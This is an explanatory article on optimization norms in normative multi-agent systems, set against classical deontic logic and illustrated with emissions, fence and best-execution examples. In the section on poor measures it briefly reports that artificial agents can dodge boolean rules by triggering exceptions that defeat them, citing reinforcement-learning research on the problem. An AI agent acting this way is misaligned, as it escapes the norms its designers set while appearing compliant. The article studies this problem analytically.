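# Optimization norms in normative multi-agent systems and how they differ from classical deontic norms

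## Norms for artificial agents and the classical logic of obligation

A norm is a standard of behaviour that an agent ought to meet but can break, such as a speed limit or the due date on a library book. Computer scientists use norms to govern groups of artificial agents, and they took much of the logic of norms from philosophy, where it covers obligations, permissions and prohibitions. These classical norms are boolean, meaning that a situation or action either satisfies the norm or violates it. Other norms, such as the request to keep one's carbon footprint as small as possible, give people a quantity to minimise without setting a level that is low enough. Ghose and Savarimuthu (2013), in *Norms as objectives*, named these optimization norms and argued that research on artificial agents had largely ignored them.

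### Agents and their norms

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and decides for itself what to do. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment, each with its own goals. Driverless cars on a road network are one example, and people can also be agents in such a system. In classical systems, programmers specified an agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. Many developers now build agents around large language models instead. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) stress in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that it is much harder to see why such an agent acts as it does, because its knowledge is stored in the weights of a neural network.

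Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that designers can fix in advance every move an agent may make only in small, controlled environments, because unforeseen situations keep arising elsewhere. In an open system, which outsiders' agents can join, the designer may not even have written the agents. Designers therefore set standards of behaviour, such as driving safely, and let the agents decide how to act on them. The result is a normative multi-agent system, a set of interacting autonomous agents together with explicit norms that guide their behaviour and that they can violate.

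Norms make sense only where there is more than one individual. The opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), a volume edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, illustrates this with a lone individual, who may develop regular patterns of behaviour under pressure from the environment. Those patterns are habits, whereas a norm regulates dealings between an individual and others and exists because the others in some sense agree that it does.

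Agents do not always learn norms by watching others, which is one practical reason to write the norms down. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents could join a community's debate only if they followed its norms. The researchers invented the norms so that no model could have encountered them in training. Baseline agents failed to learn them even when this would have made their answers more accurate, and they copied other members' meaningless quirks along with the rules the community enforced.

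### Preventing a violation or punishing it

Once a norm exists, the designer has to get agents to comply with it. The designer can use regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or enforcement, which leaves them possible but detects them and attaches a consequence, usually a sanction.

Public transport uses both detection and prevention. On many railways, passengers can board without a ticket and risk being caught by an inspector, while metro stations have barriers that open only for a valid ticket. Andrighetto and colleagues' volume notes that a determined passenger can break the barrier, so violations become rare but not impossible. Singh, Arrott and colleagues describe a similar choice in *The Uses of Norms*. They designed the software governance of the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which institutions share instruments such as underwater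 vehicles. They could place a guard in front of each participant to let through only compliant actions, or they could let participants act and use a monitor to detect violations. They needed the monitor because the participants were independent research institutions, and a guard suits only participants that are not really autonomous.

Some norms are enforced by making violation impossible. A designer can sometimes do this for a prohibition by putting up a barrier, but doing it for an obligation to act would require making an autonomous agent act. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of returning books to the library within two weeks. A barrier cannot make a borrower return a book, so the library can only fine those who keep one too long.

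Where both regimentation and enforcement are available, each has drawbacks. Regimentation makes a system more predictable, but Grossi and colleagues report a common view that it also makes the system less flexible and less efficient. They illustrate this with a norm against throwing a six. A designer who can only block actions in advance has to forbid throwing the die at all. They propose allowing the throw and undoing it if it is a six, though this requires actions that can be undone. Enforcement depends on monitors, which miss some violations, and on sanctions of the right size. A mild sanction does not deter agents, and an agent that has already incurred a very harsh one has little reason to avoid the next violation.

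Violations should arguably also remain possible. Slavkovik and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that breaks a 50 km/h limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency. A car unable to exceed the limit would be a worse car. A designer who leaves illegal behaviour out of the specification also cannot state what should happen when it occurs. Stating this requires a language that distinguishes what ought to be the case from what is the case.

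### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic is such a language. Its name comes from a Greek word for what is binding, and McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, date its start as an academic discipline to a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Most later work builds on or argues with a version called standard deontic logic, which adds an operator O to ordinary logic. If p stands for a statement such as "the book is back by Friday", Op means that p ought to be the case. Logicians define prohibition (F, for "forbidden") and permission (P) from O. A statement p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory, and permitted when its negation is not obligatory.

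Logicians define the operators using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) set out the usual construction in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*. Each world has a non-empty set of ideal alternatives, which are the worlds where everything is as it should be by the standards of that world. Something is obligatory if it is true in all of these ideal worlds, permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none.

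| Formula | Reading | Definition from O | True when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Op | p is obligatory | (basic) | p holds in every ideal world |
| Fp | p is forbidden | O(not p) | p holds in no ideal world |
| Pp | p is permitted | not O(not p) | p holds in at least one ideal world |

In standard deontic logic, obligations never conflict. Op and O(not p) cannot both hold, because every ideal world would then contain both p and its negation. No world can contain both, and there is always at least one ideal world. If p is obligatory, so is anything p logically implies. When p cannot be true without q, Op therefore implies Oq, since q is true in every ideal world where p is true.

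That inheritance principle implies that if you ought to mail the letter, you ought to mail the letter or burn it, a puzzle known as Ross's paradox. Some logicians would give up the principle for that reason. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, want to keep at least a restricted form of it, because someone told that killing is forbidden must surely be able to infer that killing by strangling is forbidden too.

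### Obligations that follow a violation

The classical logic of obligation has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which are rules about what to do once another rule is broken. Examples are "if the books are late, you must pay a fine" and "if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that such rules are common in law and morals because people neglect their duties from time to time, and it matters what they do next. Designers who choose enforcement over regimentation routinely deal with these rules.

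The logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot supplied what has become a stock example, which they discuss in *Contrary-to-duty obligations* (1996). The regulations for a holiday cottage state:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be a white fence.

These rules are easy to follow and clearly consistent. If f stands for "there is a fence" and w for "there is a white fence", the no-fence rule is O(not f). The white-fence rule has two natural translations, but both are flawed.

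Suppose the translation is "if f, then Ow". Now the owner puts up a fence, so f is true and Ow follows. A white fence is a fence, so Of follows by the inheritance principle. But O(not f) still holds, and it is inconsistent with Of. A sensible set of regulations therefore becomes contradictory when someone breaks one of them, which is when the owner needs to consult it.

Suppose instead that the obligation covers the whole conditional, O(if f, then w). This is consistent, but the white-fence rule then adds nothing to O(not f). The ideal worlds contain no fences, and a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true, so O(not f) already implies O(if f, then w). It also implies O(if f, then the fence is purple).

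Logicians have tried several quick repairs. One is to drop the principle that obligations never conflict and accept that the cottage owner faces a dilemma. But the owner does not seem to face one, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in logics otherwise like the standard one, a single dilemma makes every statement obligatory. Another repair is to separate the obligations in time. This helps when a promise is broken on Friday and an apology is due on Saturday, but it does not help with the fence, because the fence and its colour exist at the same time.

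A third repair treats the white-fence rule as an exception that cancels the no-fence rule. Prakken and Sergot reply by adding a real exception, which permits a fence if the cottage is by the sea. An owner by the sea with a fence has violated nothing, but an inland owner with a white fence has violated the no-fence rule despite meeting the white-fence rule, and still owes any fine for having a fence. A logic that treats the two owners alike fails to represent the inland owner's violation.

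They trace the problem to the way standard deontic logic sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal. Every world with a fence is non-ideal, whatever the fence's colour. The white-fence rule is a comparison among these non-ideal worlds, which the logic cannot express.

The usual remedy is a conditional obligation, O(p|q), read "given q, it ought to be that p". Logicians interpret it by ranking worlds from better to worse and counting O(p|q) as true when p holds in the best of the worlds where q holds. If worlds without a fence rank above those with a white fence, and these above those with a black one, then the best worlds have no fence, and the best worlds with a fence have a white one. The cottage rules become O(not f) and O(w|f), which do not contradict each other.

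In the conditional account, Ow, an outright obligation to have a white fence, does not follow from O(w|f) and the fact that there is a fence. Allowing this step would bring back the old contradiction. As Pigozzi and van der Torre observe, the account therefore represents the rules well but does little to address the fact that one of them is already broken. It also leaves the norms themselves boolean, so a cottage with a white fence violates the no-fence rule and satisfies the white-fence rule, with no degrees of violation or satisfaction.

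### The parts of an optimization problem

Optimization is a branch of mathematics that deals with amounts and has its own vocabulary. For example, a haulage firm has to move 50 loads this month, some by lorry and some by rail. Moving a load by lorry emits 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide and costs €400, while moving it by rail emits 1 tonne and costs €600. The railway can take at most 40 loads, and the firm has €27,000 to spend.

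The quantities that the firm controls are the variables: x loads by lorry and y loads by rail, both whole numbers and neither below zero. The conditions that any plan has to meet are the constraints, and the quantity to make as small or as large as possible is the objective. Written out, the problem is:

- minimize 3x + y
- subject to x + y = 50, y ≤ 40 and 400x + 600y ≤ 27,000.

A feasible solution is any choice of x and y that meets all the constraints. Since x must equal 50 − y, the cost is 20,000 + 200y euros, and the budget allows at most 35 loads by rail. That leaves 36 feasible solutions, with 0 to 35 loads by rail. Emissions are 150 − 2y tonnes, so moving a load from road to rail cuts emissions by 2 tonnes. A feasible solution is optimal if no other feasible solution has a better objective value. The only optimal solution here is 15 loads by lorry and 35 by rail, which emits 80 tonnes.

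The optimum depends on the constraints as much as on the objective. With another €1,000, the firm could send 40 loads by rail and cut emissions to 70 tonnes, so the previous plan would no longer be optimal. With a budget under €20,000, no plan would be feasible, so none would be optimal. If lorries and trains emitted the same amount per load, all 36 plans would tie as optimal.

If a regulator orders the firm to "emit no more than 100 tonnes", 11 of the 36 feasible plans satisfy the norm and the other 25 violate it. If the regulator instead says "emit as little as you can", the order gives the firm an objective, and the best plan under that objective depends on what the firm is able to do.

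## What an optimization norm is and how one is derived from a rule

A duty to emit as little as possible is hard to enforce in the usual way because no figure separates compliance from violation. Ghose and Savarimuthu imagine future "carbon tribunals" that hear cases against organisations accused of failing to cut their emissions. Regulators today tend to state such a duty as a number of tonnes, which Ghose and Savarimuthu regard as a compromise. They hold that the duty in its purest form is the objective "minimize carbon footprint". An accused organisation could defend itself by using its records to show that it always chose the lowest-emission option available.

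### The definition

An optimization norm is a norm whose content is an objective to maximize or minimize, or the ranking of options that the objective produces. The haulage firm's objective ranks its 36 feasible plans, from the one that emits 80 tonnes to the lorry-only plan, which emits 150.

The ranking contains less information than the objective, because different objectives can produce the same ranking. A regulator who counted kilograms instead of tonnes would rank the plans the same way. So would one who ordered the firm to send as many loads by rail as it can, because trains emit less per load.

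Ghose and Savarimuthu say that optimization norms cannot be evaluated as simply satisfied or violated. On its own, a plan that emits 80 tonnes neither satisfies nor violates "emit as little as you can". A bigger budget would have allowed a cleaner plan, so a tribunal can judge this one only if it knows the option set, the alternatives open to the agent when it chose. Ghose and Savarimuthu count this as an advantage. When new technology makes deeper cuts possible, or a bad market makes them harder, the regulator has to revise a numerical target but can leave "minimize carbon footprint" unchanged.

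The same formula could also describe a private goal, and Ghose and Savarimuthu intend their methods for individuals' own objectives as well as for social norms. "Minimize carbon footprint" is a norm for the organisation only because other people expect it to pursue that objective and can hold it to account.

### From rule to objective

Ghose and Savarimuthu also make a larger claim, that objectives lie behind most ordinary norms, and at one point they extend it to every norm. They give a procedure for finding the objective behind a rule:

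1. Identify the action that the rule constrains.
2. Find a quantity that measures that action. They call this the task measure.
3. Decide whether the rule calls for more of the quantity or less.

They apply it to bans on littering and paying invoices late, and to a duty to consult widely before taking decisions in an organisation.

| Ordinary rule | Action | Task measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
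| Do not litter | Littering | Extent of littering | Minimize |
| Do not delay paying invoices | Delaying payment | Time from receipt to payment | Minimize |
| Consult widely before deciding | Consulting | Extent of consultation | Maximize |

Ghose and Savarimuthu think the objective is more basic than the rule because people sometimes break the rule with good excuse. For example, someone might drop a bag of sandwiches on a park bench to stop a child stepping into traffic. They infer that the flat ban on littering simplifies a subtler aim of keeping littering to a minimum. The example does not quite support this. Holding on to the bag would have produced less litter, so dropping it also conflicts with the aim of minimizing litter. The rescuer is excused because the child's safety is a more important aim, and a flat ban with an exception for emergencies would excuse the rescuer too.

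The invoice rule is a better example. A firm that pays a day late and a firm that pays three months late both break the rule, but the supplier minds the second far more, and the number of days measures the difference. However, the objective goes further than the rule, because a firm with 30 days to pay now has a reason to pay on the first day.

The procedure yields an objective but not a complete optimization problem, which would also need constraints. Constraints are usually the hard part to model, but an agent can often manage without them. To choose between two options under the littering norm, it only has to tell which involves less litter, without working out how much each involves.

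Ghose and Savarimuthu generalise from these examples that a minimizing objective underlies each prohibition and a maximizing objective underlies each obligation. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, and similarly, minimizing an objective is the same as maximizing its negative. Whether a rule leads to a minimization or a maximization therefore depends only on its wording. For example, "do not pay late" suggests minimizing delay and "pay promptly" suggests maximizing promptness, but both objectives rank the possible payment dates identically. Permission, the remaining notion of classical deontic logic, has no corresponding type of objective in this scheme.

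Fairness norms take more work to encode because they concern how a burden is divided among several agents. Ghose and Savarimuthu suggest encoding them as load-balancing objectives. One such objective is to minimize the largest share, and another is to minimize the gap between the largest and smallest shares. The two can favor different divisions. Suppose four robots can divide 16 jobs either as 7, 3, 3 and 3 or as 6, 6, 3 and 1. The second division has the smaller maximum, but the first has the smaller gap, 4 jobs against 5. The designer has to decide which objective defines fairness here.

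### When the measure is a poor one

The procedure gives little help with decisions like that one. "Extent of littering" specifies what to measure but not how. Counting items makes a cigarette end as bad as a mattress, while weighing them makes cigarette ends hardly matter. The extent of consultation could be the number of people asked, the number who reply, or how far their replies change the decision. The last is closest to the purpose of consultation but is also the hardest to measure.

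A poor measure may do no harm until circumstances change. "Send as many loads by rail as you can" works as well as "minimize emissions" while trains are cleaner than lorries. Suppose the haulage firm buys electric lorries that cost the same to run but emit half a tonne per load, half as much as a train. The cleanest plan is then to send all 50 loads by road, which emits 25 tonnes. A firm that still maximizes rail loads sends 35 by train and 15 by road, which emits 42.5 tonnes.

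An agent can also game a measure, which means improving the figure without serving the measure's purpose. A firm told to minimize the time between receiving an invoice and paying it can return invoices over trivial errors. The count restarts when the corrected version arrives, but the supplier waits just as long for the money. A manager told to maximize the number of people consulted can email a thousand staff the evening before the decision, without giving them any more say in it.

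People game boolean rules too, but an agent that comfortably meets a threshold has no reason to keep manipulating the figure. Under an optimization norm, each further manipulation improves the agent's standing.

Artificial agents can get around boolean rules by making them inapplicable. In some logics one norm can defeat another, as an exception defeats a general ban, so an agent that brings about the exception escapes the ban without violating it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this problem in agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. It separately counts non-compliance when the agent was responsible for defeating the norm. An agent is exempt if the path it had earlier taken best served one of its goals, kept violations to a minimum and was expected to comply fully with the norms in question. Presumably this spares agents that defeated a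 norm only by accident.

The invoice objective would be harder to repair in this way. The designer would have to separate the days saved by paying sooner from those saved by restarting the clock, but the task measure records only the total.

### Preference values and penalties

Even with a sound measure, a regulator needs a way to record how good each outcome is and what penalty it attracts. Ghose and Savarimuthu considered two tools for this: a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and a preference relation, which only ranks the outcomes. They found the preference relation unsuitable because it does not naturally supply a degree of compliance. A regulator who knows only that a plan came third cannot tell how well the firm did. A utility function arguably does supply a degree, but in their view neither tool works well for a norm that people assess on several different scales,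 some numerical and some verbal. For example, an inspector might measure a firm's emissions in tonnes and rate its record-keeping as low, medium or high.

They chose a structure called a c-semiring, which other researchers had developed for problems with too many constraints to satisfy at once. A c-semiring is a set of preference values with one operation for comparing them and another for combining them. Formally, it is a five-part object ⟨A, ⊕, ⊗, 0, 1⟩ that meets these conditions:

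- A is a set of preference values that includes a worst value, 0, and a best value, 1.
- ⊕, the comparing operation, takes any two values in A and returns a value in A. Order and grouping make no difference to the result. For every a in A, a ⊕ a = a, a ⊕ 0 = a and a ⊕ 1 = 1.
- ⊗, the combining operation, also takes two values in A and returns a value in A, and order and grouping again make no difference. For every a in A, a ⊗ 1 = a and a ⊗ 0 = 0.
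- ⊗ distributes over ⊕, so that a ⊗ (b ⊕ c) = (a ⊗ b) ⊕ (a ⊗ c).

A value v₁ is at least as good as v₂, written v₁ ⪰ v₂, when v₁ ⊕ v₂ = v₁. The symbols 0 and 1 denote the worst and best values, which need not be the numbers 0 and 1.

Tonnes of carbon fit the definition if ⊕ picks the smaller of two amounts and ⊗ adds them. The best value, written 1 in the definition, is then zero tonnes, and the worst is an infinite amount. In the haulage firm's original problem, the best plan emits 45 tonnes from lorries and 35 from trains, so 45 ⊗ 35 = 80. The next-best plan emits 82 tonnes, so comparing the two gives 80 ⊕ 82 = 80.

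Ghose and Savarimuthu's own example has only three values, low, medium and high, with low as the worst and high as the best.

| Values | Compared (⊕) | Combined (⊗) |
|---|---|---|
| low and medium | medium | low |
| medium and high | high | medium |
| low and high | high | low |

Comparing two values returns the better one, and combining them returns the worse one. The general conditions determine the remaining cases, except for medium combined with medium, which could be medium or low. Ghose and Savarimuthu treat it as medium in a later example. If it were low, two half-hearted efforts would together count as a failure.

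A valued optimization norm adds penalties to these values. It is a function n: S → A × ℝ that gives each state s in S a pair ⟨v, r⟩, where v is a preference value and r is a penalty, expressed as a real number. A state is a complete assignment of values to the variables, such as 15 loads by lorry and 35 by rail. A state with the best value has a penalty of 0. If one state's value is at least as good as another's, its penalty is no higher, so states with equal values have equal penalties.

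Ghose and Savarimuthu write that a better state should always have a lower penalty, but their formula requires only that its penalty be no higher. A norm that never penalised anyone would therefore satisfy the formula.

Two statements, p and q, illustrate the definition. For the haulage firm, p could be "the freight goes by rail" and q could be "the depot is heated without gas".

| State | Preference value | Penalty |
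|---|---|---|
| p and q both true | high | 0 |
| only q true | medium | 5 |
| only p true | medium | 5 |
| neither true | low | 10 |

A boolean norm that required both p and q would treat the last three rows alike. Under the valued norm, a firm that does one of the two things receives half the penalty of a firm that does neither. The labels "low", "medium" and "high" don't determine that ratio. Penalties of 0, 1 and 500 would also meet the definition, so the designer has to decide how much worse each step down is. However, both medium states must have the same penalty.

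The penalties attach to states, whatever the agent was able to do. If the railway is closed, the best state the firm can reach is the one where only q is true. The norm still assigns that state a penalty of 5, which the firm would have good grounds to contest. Ghose and Savarimuthu's informal account of an optimization norm depends on the option set, but their formal version does not include one. A designer who uses both must choose which one determines the fine.

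A designer can also merge several c-semirings into one, so that a degree of compliance becomes a pair. Ghose and Savarimuthu give the examples ⟨low, 0.7⟩ and ⟨medium, 0.55⟩, which combine a word from the three-valued scale with a number between 0 and 1. Compared part by part, neither pair is better than the other. With a single utility number, the designer would have to decide how many hundredths a step from low to medium is worth, and the c-semiring avoids this. The advantage partly disappears once the designer sets penalties, because penalties are ordinary numbers, and setting 20 for one pair and 30 for the other ranks the two.

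### Optimizing the rules and optimizing within them

Other researchers use optimization for a different purpose, to decide which norms to have. In *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (2025), Alechina, Logan and Perelli studied how to find the minimum-cost set of prohibitions that achieves a system designer's goal. The cost can be the expense of enforcing a prohibition or the loss to the agents who have to obey it. They credit Perelli with introducing a related problem in 2019 called "norm optimization", which is easy to confuse with "optimization norm".

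Their example is a road junction with two vehicles, one travelling north–south and the other east–west. The vehicles crash if both go at once, so the norm works like a traffic light, forbidding each vehicle to go on alternate turns. If the north–south vehicle is an ambulance, the designer might set the cost of stopping it at 100 and the cost of stopping the other at 1. The average cost of alternating is then 50.5 per turn. If the other vehicle goes only once in every hundred turns, the average falls to about 2, and if it goes once in a thousand, to about 1.1.

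In this case the average cost keeps falling as the other vehicle's turns become rarer, so no fixed cycle that lets both vehicles through has the lowest average cost. Alechina and colleagues show that a designer cannot always find a norm with the lowest average cost, because such a norm can require infinite memory. For a restricted class of goals, a designer can still find a norm whose average cost is as close to the lowest as desired. Whatever cycle the designer sets, each vehicle faces an ordinary boolean rule, which either permits or forbids it to go on a given turn.

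Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, help an authority select from a list of proposed rules. They use linear programming, a standard method for optimization problems whose objective and constraints involve only weighted sums. One of their examples has five candidate rules for an airport border:

- All passengers may cross freely.
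- All passengers must register their passports.
- All passengers must fill in a form.
- Local passengers must fill in a form.
- Visitors must fill in a form.

Some of these rules are incompatible or redundant. For instance, free crossing rules out compulsory passport registration. If every rule counts equally, the largest acceptable sets contain two rules, and there are four such sets. One of them requires everyone to register a passport and visitors to fill in a form. An authority that adopts this set has maximized the number of rules, but visitors only have to follow them.

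Optimization norms also differ from the goals that an agent pursues within the rules. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (Odelstad and Boman, 2018) describes robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot tries to gather as much waste as it can per unit of time, and norms limit how close it may come to the others. A protected zone of nine squares surrounds each robot. If two robots' zones do not overlap, neither robot may make a move that causes an overlap of two or three squares, but an overlap of one is allowed. Among the permitted moves, the robot chooses the one whose result it ranks highest.

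Suppose a robot whose zone overlaps no other has three possible moves. The first yields 9 kilograms of waste with an overlap of three squares, the second 5 kilograms with an overlap of one, and the third 2 kilograms with no overlap. Under Odelstad and Boman's norms, the robot chooses the second move. Under an optimization norm to keep the overlap as small as possible, it would choose the third. If the robots' owner ordered them to collect as much waste as they could, that order would also be an optimization norm, with the same formula as the robot's own wish.

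Researchers still combine maximizing agents with boolean limits. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) concerns agents that learn a policy, a way of choosing actions in each situation, by maximizing rewards. The aim is to find the policy with the highest utility among those that satisfy norms such as respect for private spaces and cultural ideas of decency. Maximizing is part of the agent's mission, and the norms constrain it, as the budget did for the haulage firm.

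### Later use of the idea

The term "optimization norm" does not seem to be widely used. Alechina and colleagues begin their paper by citing about two dozen earlier works on implementing and synthesising norms, but not *Norms as objectives*. Their subject is different, so this is only weak evidence. However, recent work on grading compliance also uses its own terms.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) gives each norm a "satisfaction function" that returns a real number. An agent satisfies the norm if its score is zero or more and violates it if the score is negative, with lower negative scores indicating more severe violations. For an emissions limit of 100 tonnes, the score could be 100 minus the firm's emissions, so a firm that emits 80 tonnes would score 20 and one that emits 110 would score −10. A weighted sum of the scores, called the "conscience score", rewards the firm for going further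 below the limit, as an optimization norm would. Unlike an optimization norm, the function also has a fixed threshold between satisfaction and violation.

In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), norms remain boolean and each has a weight. A decision's score is the total weight of the norms violated in the worst case compatible with the available information. The logic uses the worst case because assuming the best would be unrealistic, and averaging would be unjustified when the possible cases may not be equally likely. An agent can minimize this score, but the score only adds up the weights of violated ordinary rules, so exceeding an emissions limit by one tonne adds as much as exceeding it by a thousand.

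## What counts as complying

An inspector can enforce a limit of 100 tonnes using only the firm's emissions figure, but enforcing "emit as little as you can" also requires knowing about the plans the firm turned down.

### The formal test

Let C be the option set, and let m(a) be the value of the task measure for an option a, such as the tonnes of carbon that a plan emits. Under a norm to minimize m:

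- A choice a from C complies if C contains no option b with m(b) < m(a).

For a norm that requires maximizing m, the inequality is reversed. If several options tie for best, an agent complies by choosing any of them. An agent with only one option complies by taking it.

The haulage firm's plan to send 35 loads by rail therefore complies if the firm's budget is €27,000 but not if it is €28,000, because the extra money would pay for a cleaner plan. The plan still either complies or doesn't, which raises the question of whether an optimization norm is just an ordinary obligation.

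### Local and global compliance

The formal test covers one choice, but most agents make many. Ghose and Savarimuthu extend it in two ways. Local compliance requires each choice to be the best one available at that moment. Global compliance requires the final state to be the best one the agent could have reached.

These can disagree. Suppose a firm has to install one of two plants and run it for two years.

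| Plant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plant | 70 tonnes | 70 tonnes | 140 tonnes |
| Improving plant | 110 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 130 tonnes |

The steady plant complies only locally, because it emits less in the year of the choice, and the improving plant complies only globally, because its total is 10 tonnes lower.

The two tests give different results because the local test here scores each plant by its first-year emissions. If the firm scored the plants by their emissions over both years, the improving plant would pass both tests. But the firm would then need a forecast for year 2 when it chose, and much of the local test's appeal is that it doesn't require one.

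Global compliance makes sense only for a task that ends, and Ghose and Savarimuthu restrict it to agents whose computation stops in a clear final state. A program that controls traffic lights year after year has no final state, so only the local test applies to it. For global compliance, the checker also has to work out every final state that the agent could have reached. Thirty successive choices between two options can lead to more than a billion different final states, while the local test needs only thirty comparisons.

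A regulator can set an end point by auditing a fixed period, but the verdict may then depend on how long the period is. The steady plant is 40 tonnes ahead of the improving plant after one year and 10 tonnes behind after two. Ghose and Savarimuthu's carbon tribunal also looks at an audit period, but in the defence they describe, a firm justifies each decision separately. A firm with the steady plant could offer that defence, but a firm with the improving plant would have to explain its first year.

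The global test also gives no guidance after a mistake. Once the firm has installed the steady plant, it can no longer reach 130 tonnes, so nothing it does in year 2 will make it globally compliant. The cottage owner in standard deontic logic faces a similar problem once the fence is up. A regulator who wants the firm to keep trying has to restart the global test from the firm's current position. The local test restarts at every choice, so an early mistake never counts against later choices.

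### Complying by giving up options

The formal test causes trouble for regulators because a choice that is best in an option set stays best in any smaller set that still contains it.

Suppose a is best in C, and D is a smaller set of options from C that includes a. No option in C scores better than a, and every option in D is also in C, so no option in D scores better than a. Therefore, a complies in D.

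The reverse does not hold, because a choice that is best in the smaller set may be a poor one in the larger set. An agent can therefore make any option pass by first discarding every better one. Suppose the haulage firm spends €3,000 of its €27,000 on office furniture before it plans the month's freight. It can then afford only 20 loads by rail, and its best remaining plan emits 110 tonnes. That plan now passes the test, though it would have failed before the purchase. Under a limit of 100 tonnes, the same plan would fail however few alternatives the firm had.

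The proof assumes that an option's score does not depend on what else is on offer. A score measured in tonnes of carbon meets this assumption, but some social norms do not. Ghose and Savarimuthu discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. From a plate of three, the guest takes the medium slice. If the largest slice is already gone, the medium slice is the largest left, so the guest has to take the small one. The medium slice is therefore acceptable in the larger set but not in the smaller one.

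One remedy is to fix the option set at an earlier date. If the tribunal judges the firm by what it could have done at the start of the month, the plan that emits 80 tonnes still counts as an option, and buying the furniture does not excuse the firm. A global test from that date has the same effect, but a local test does not, because it judges the furniture purchase separately and passes it for emitting no carbon in this example.

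An early date can be unfair to an agent that loses options through no fault of its own, such as when the railway closes. The tribunal could restore only the options that the firm itself gave up. It would then have to decide which losses were the firm's responsibility. A firm that spent the €3,000 on urgent brake repairs has a better case than one that bought furniture.

Fixing the date also doesn't account for options that appear later or that the firm never looked for. A regulator can address these by adding a duty to search for options. This duty needs a limit, because searching takes time and money and the firm could nearly always search further. The regulator might require a search once a year, or whenever prices or technology change a lot.

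### Which options count

Suppose a barge company opened on the local canal last month and carries freight more cleanly than the railway at the same price, but the haulage firm has not heard of it. If the option set contains every option that existed, the firm fails the test because of a company it did not know about. If the set contains only the options the firm knew of, the firm passes, but so would a firm that deliberately avoided finding out, because ignorance shrinks the option set just as spending the budget does.

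The usual compromise is to count the options the agent should have known of. This is fairer, but someone has to decide how much a competent haulage firm should know about barges. The same problem arises with software. A planning program that generates ten plans and picks the cleanest has complied relative to those ten. If its designer limits it to two plans, it will comply more easily and probably emit more.

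The haulage firm could cut its emissions to zero by moving no freight. The original problem ruled this out by requiring the firm to move all 50 loads. A norm that only requires a firm to minimize its emissions has no such constraint, so a regulator has to decide whether closing down counts as an option.

The checker must also choose whether to judge compliance by expected or actual results. Suppose sending a load by lorry always emits 3 tonnes. Sending it by rail normally emits 1 tonne, but one time in ten a breakdown forces the firm to use an old diesel lorry, and emissions rise to 6 tonnes. Rail's expected emissions are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 tonnes, half the lorry's. If the firm chooses rail and the train breaks down, its choice was better than the lorry on expected emissions but worse on actual emissions.

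It is fairer to judge compliance by expected results, because the firm could not have known which trains would break down. But the firm can then bias its forecasts towards whatever it already wanted to do. Actual results are still useful for checking the forecasts. For example, if trains break down one time in three, the firm should stop planning on one in ten.

### Best execution of client orders

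Financial regulators have had to settle many of these points for investment firms, which can often choose among exchanges and other trading venues when they trade for a client. Article 27 of the EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) sets out the duty of "best execution". The current text requires firms to take "all sufficient steps" to obtain the best possible result for the client, taking into account price, costs, speed, the likelihood that the trade will go through, and any other considerations relevant to the order.

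The task measure is simpler for retail clients, because the best result is the best total of price and costs. Suppose a client wants to buy 100 shares. One venue sells them at €10.00 each with €6 in fees, for a total of €1,006. Another sells them at €10.02 each with €1 in fees, for a total of €1,003. The second venue gives the better result despite its higher price.

The firm compares the venues in its execution policy that can carry out the order. This comparison alone would let a firm comply by listing only a few poor venues. Article 27 therefore requires the list to include at least the venues that allow the firm to consistently get the best result. It also requires the firm to regularly assess whether the listed venues still do so.

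The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) more explicitly requires firms to seek options. Firms will have to review their policies at least once a year and take account of new venues. A firm that uses only one venue will have to justify this and periodically compare its results with the available alternatives. These rules apply from 12 February 2028, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on firms order execution policies under MiFID II* (2026).

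A client's instructions can also narrow the option set, because a firm that receives a specific instruction has to follow it. A firm could therefore avoid the comparison by steering clients towards a venue that suits the firm. Under the Commission's regulation, a firm that lets retail clients choose the venue must set out how it avoids inducing them to pick a particular one. If an instruction covers only part of an order, the usual rules still apply to the rest.

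The regulation uses both expected and actual results. A firm chooses the venue where it expects the best result for an order. Afterwards, it compares the prices it obtained with market data, which must cover at least the most liquid venues, where trading is easiest. The firm sets its own thresholds for how far its prices may deviate from these data, so the monitoring allows for degrees of success.

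*Best Execution* (2016), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains that firms can comply without getting the best result on every occasion. They must, however, check both in advance and after the event that their arrangements work well, and correct any deficiencies. ESMA adds that "sufficient steps" is a higher standard than the "reasonable steps" in the earlier directive. Best execution is neither local nor global in Ghose and Savarimuthu's sense, because every avoidable bad trade would be a breach under a strictly local test, and a firm that trades indefinitely has no final state to judge.

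### Risk "as low as reasonably practicable"

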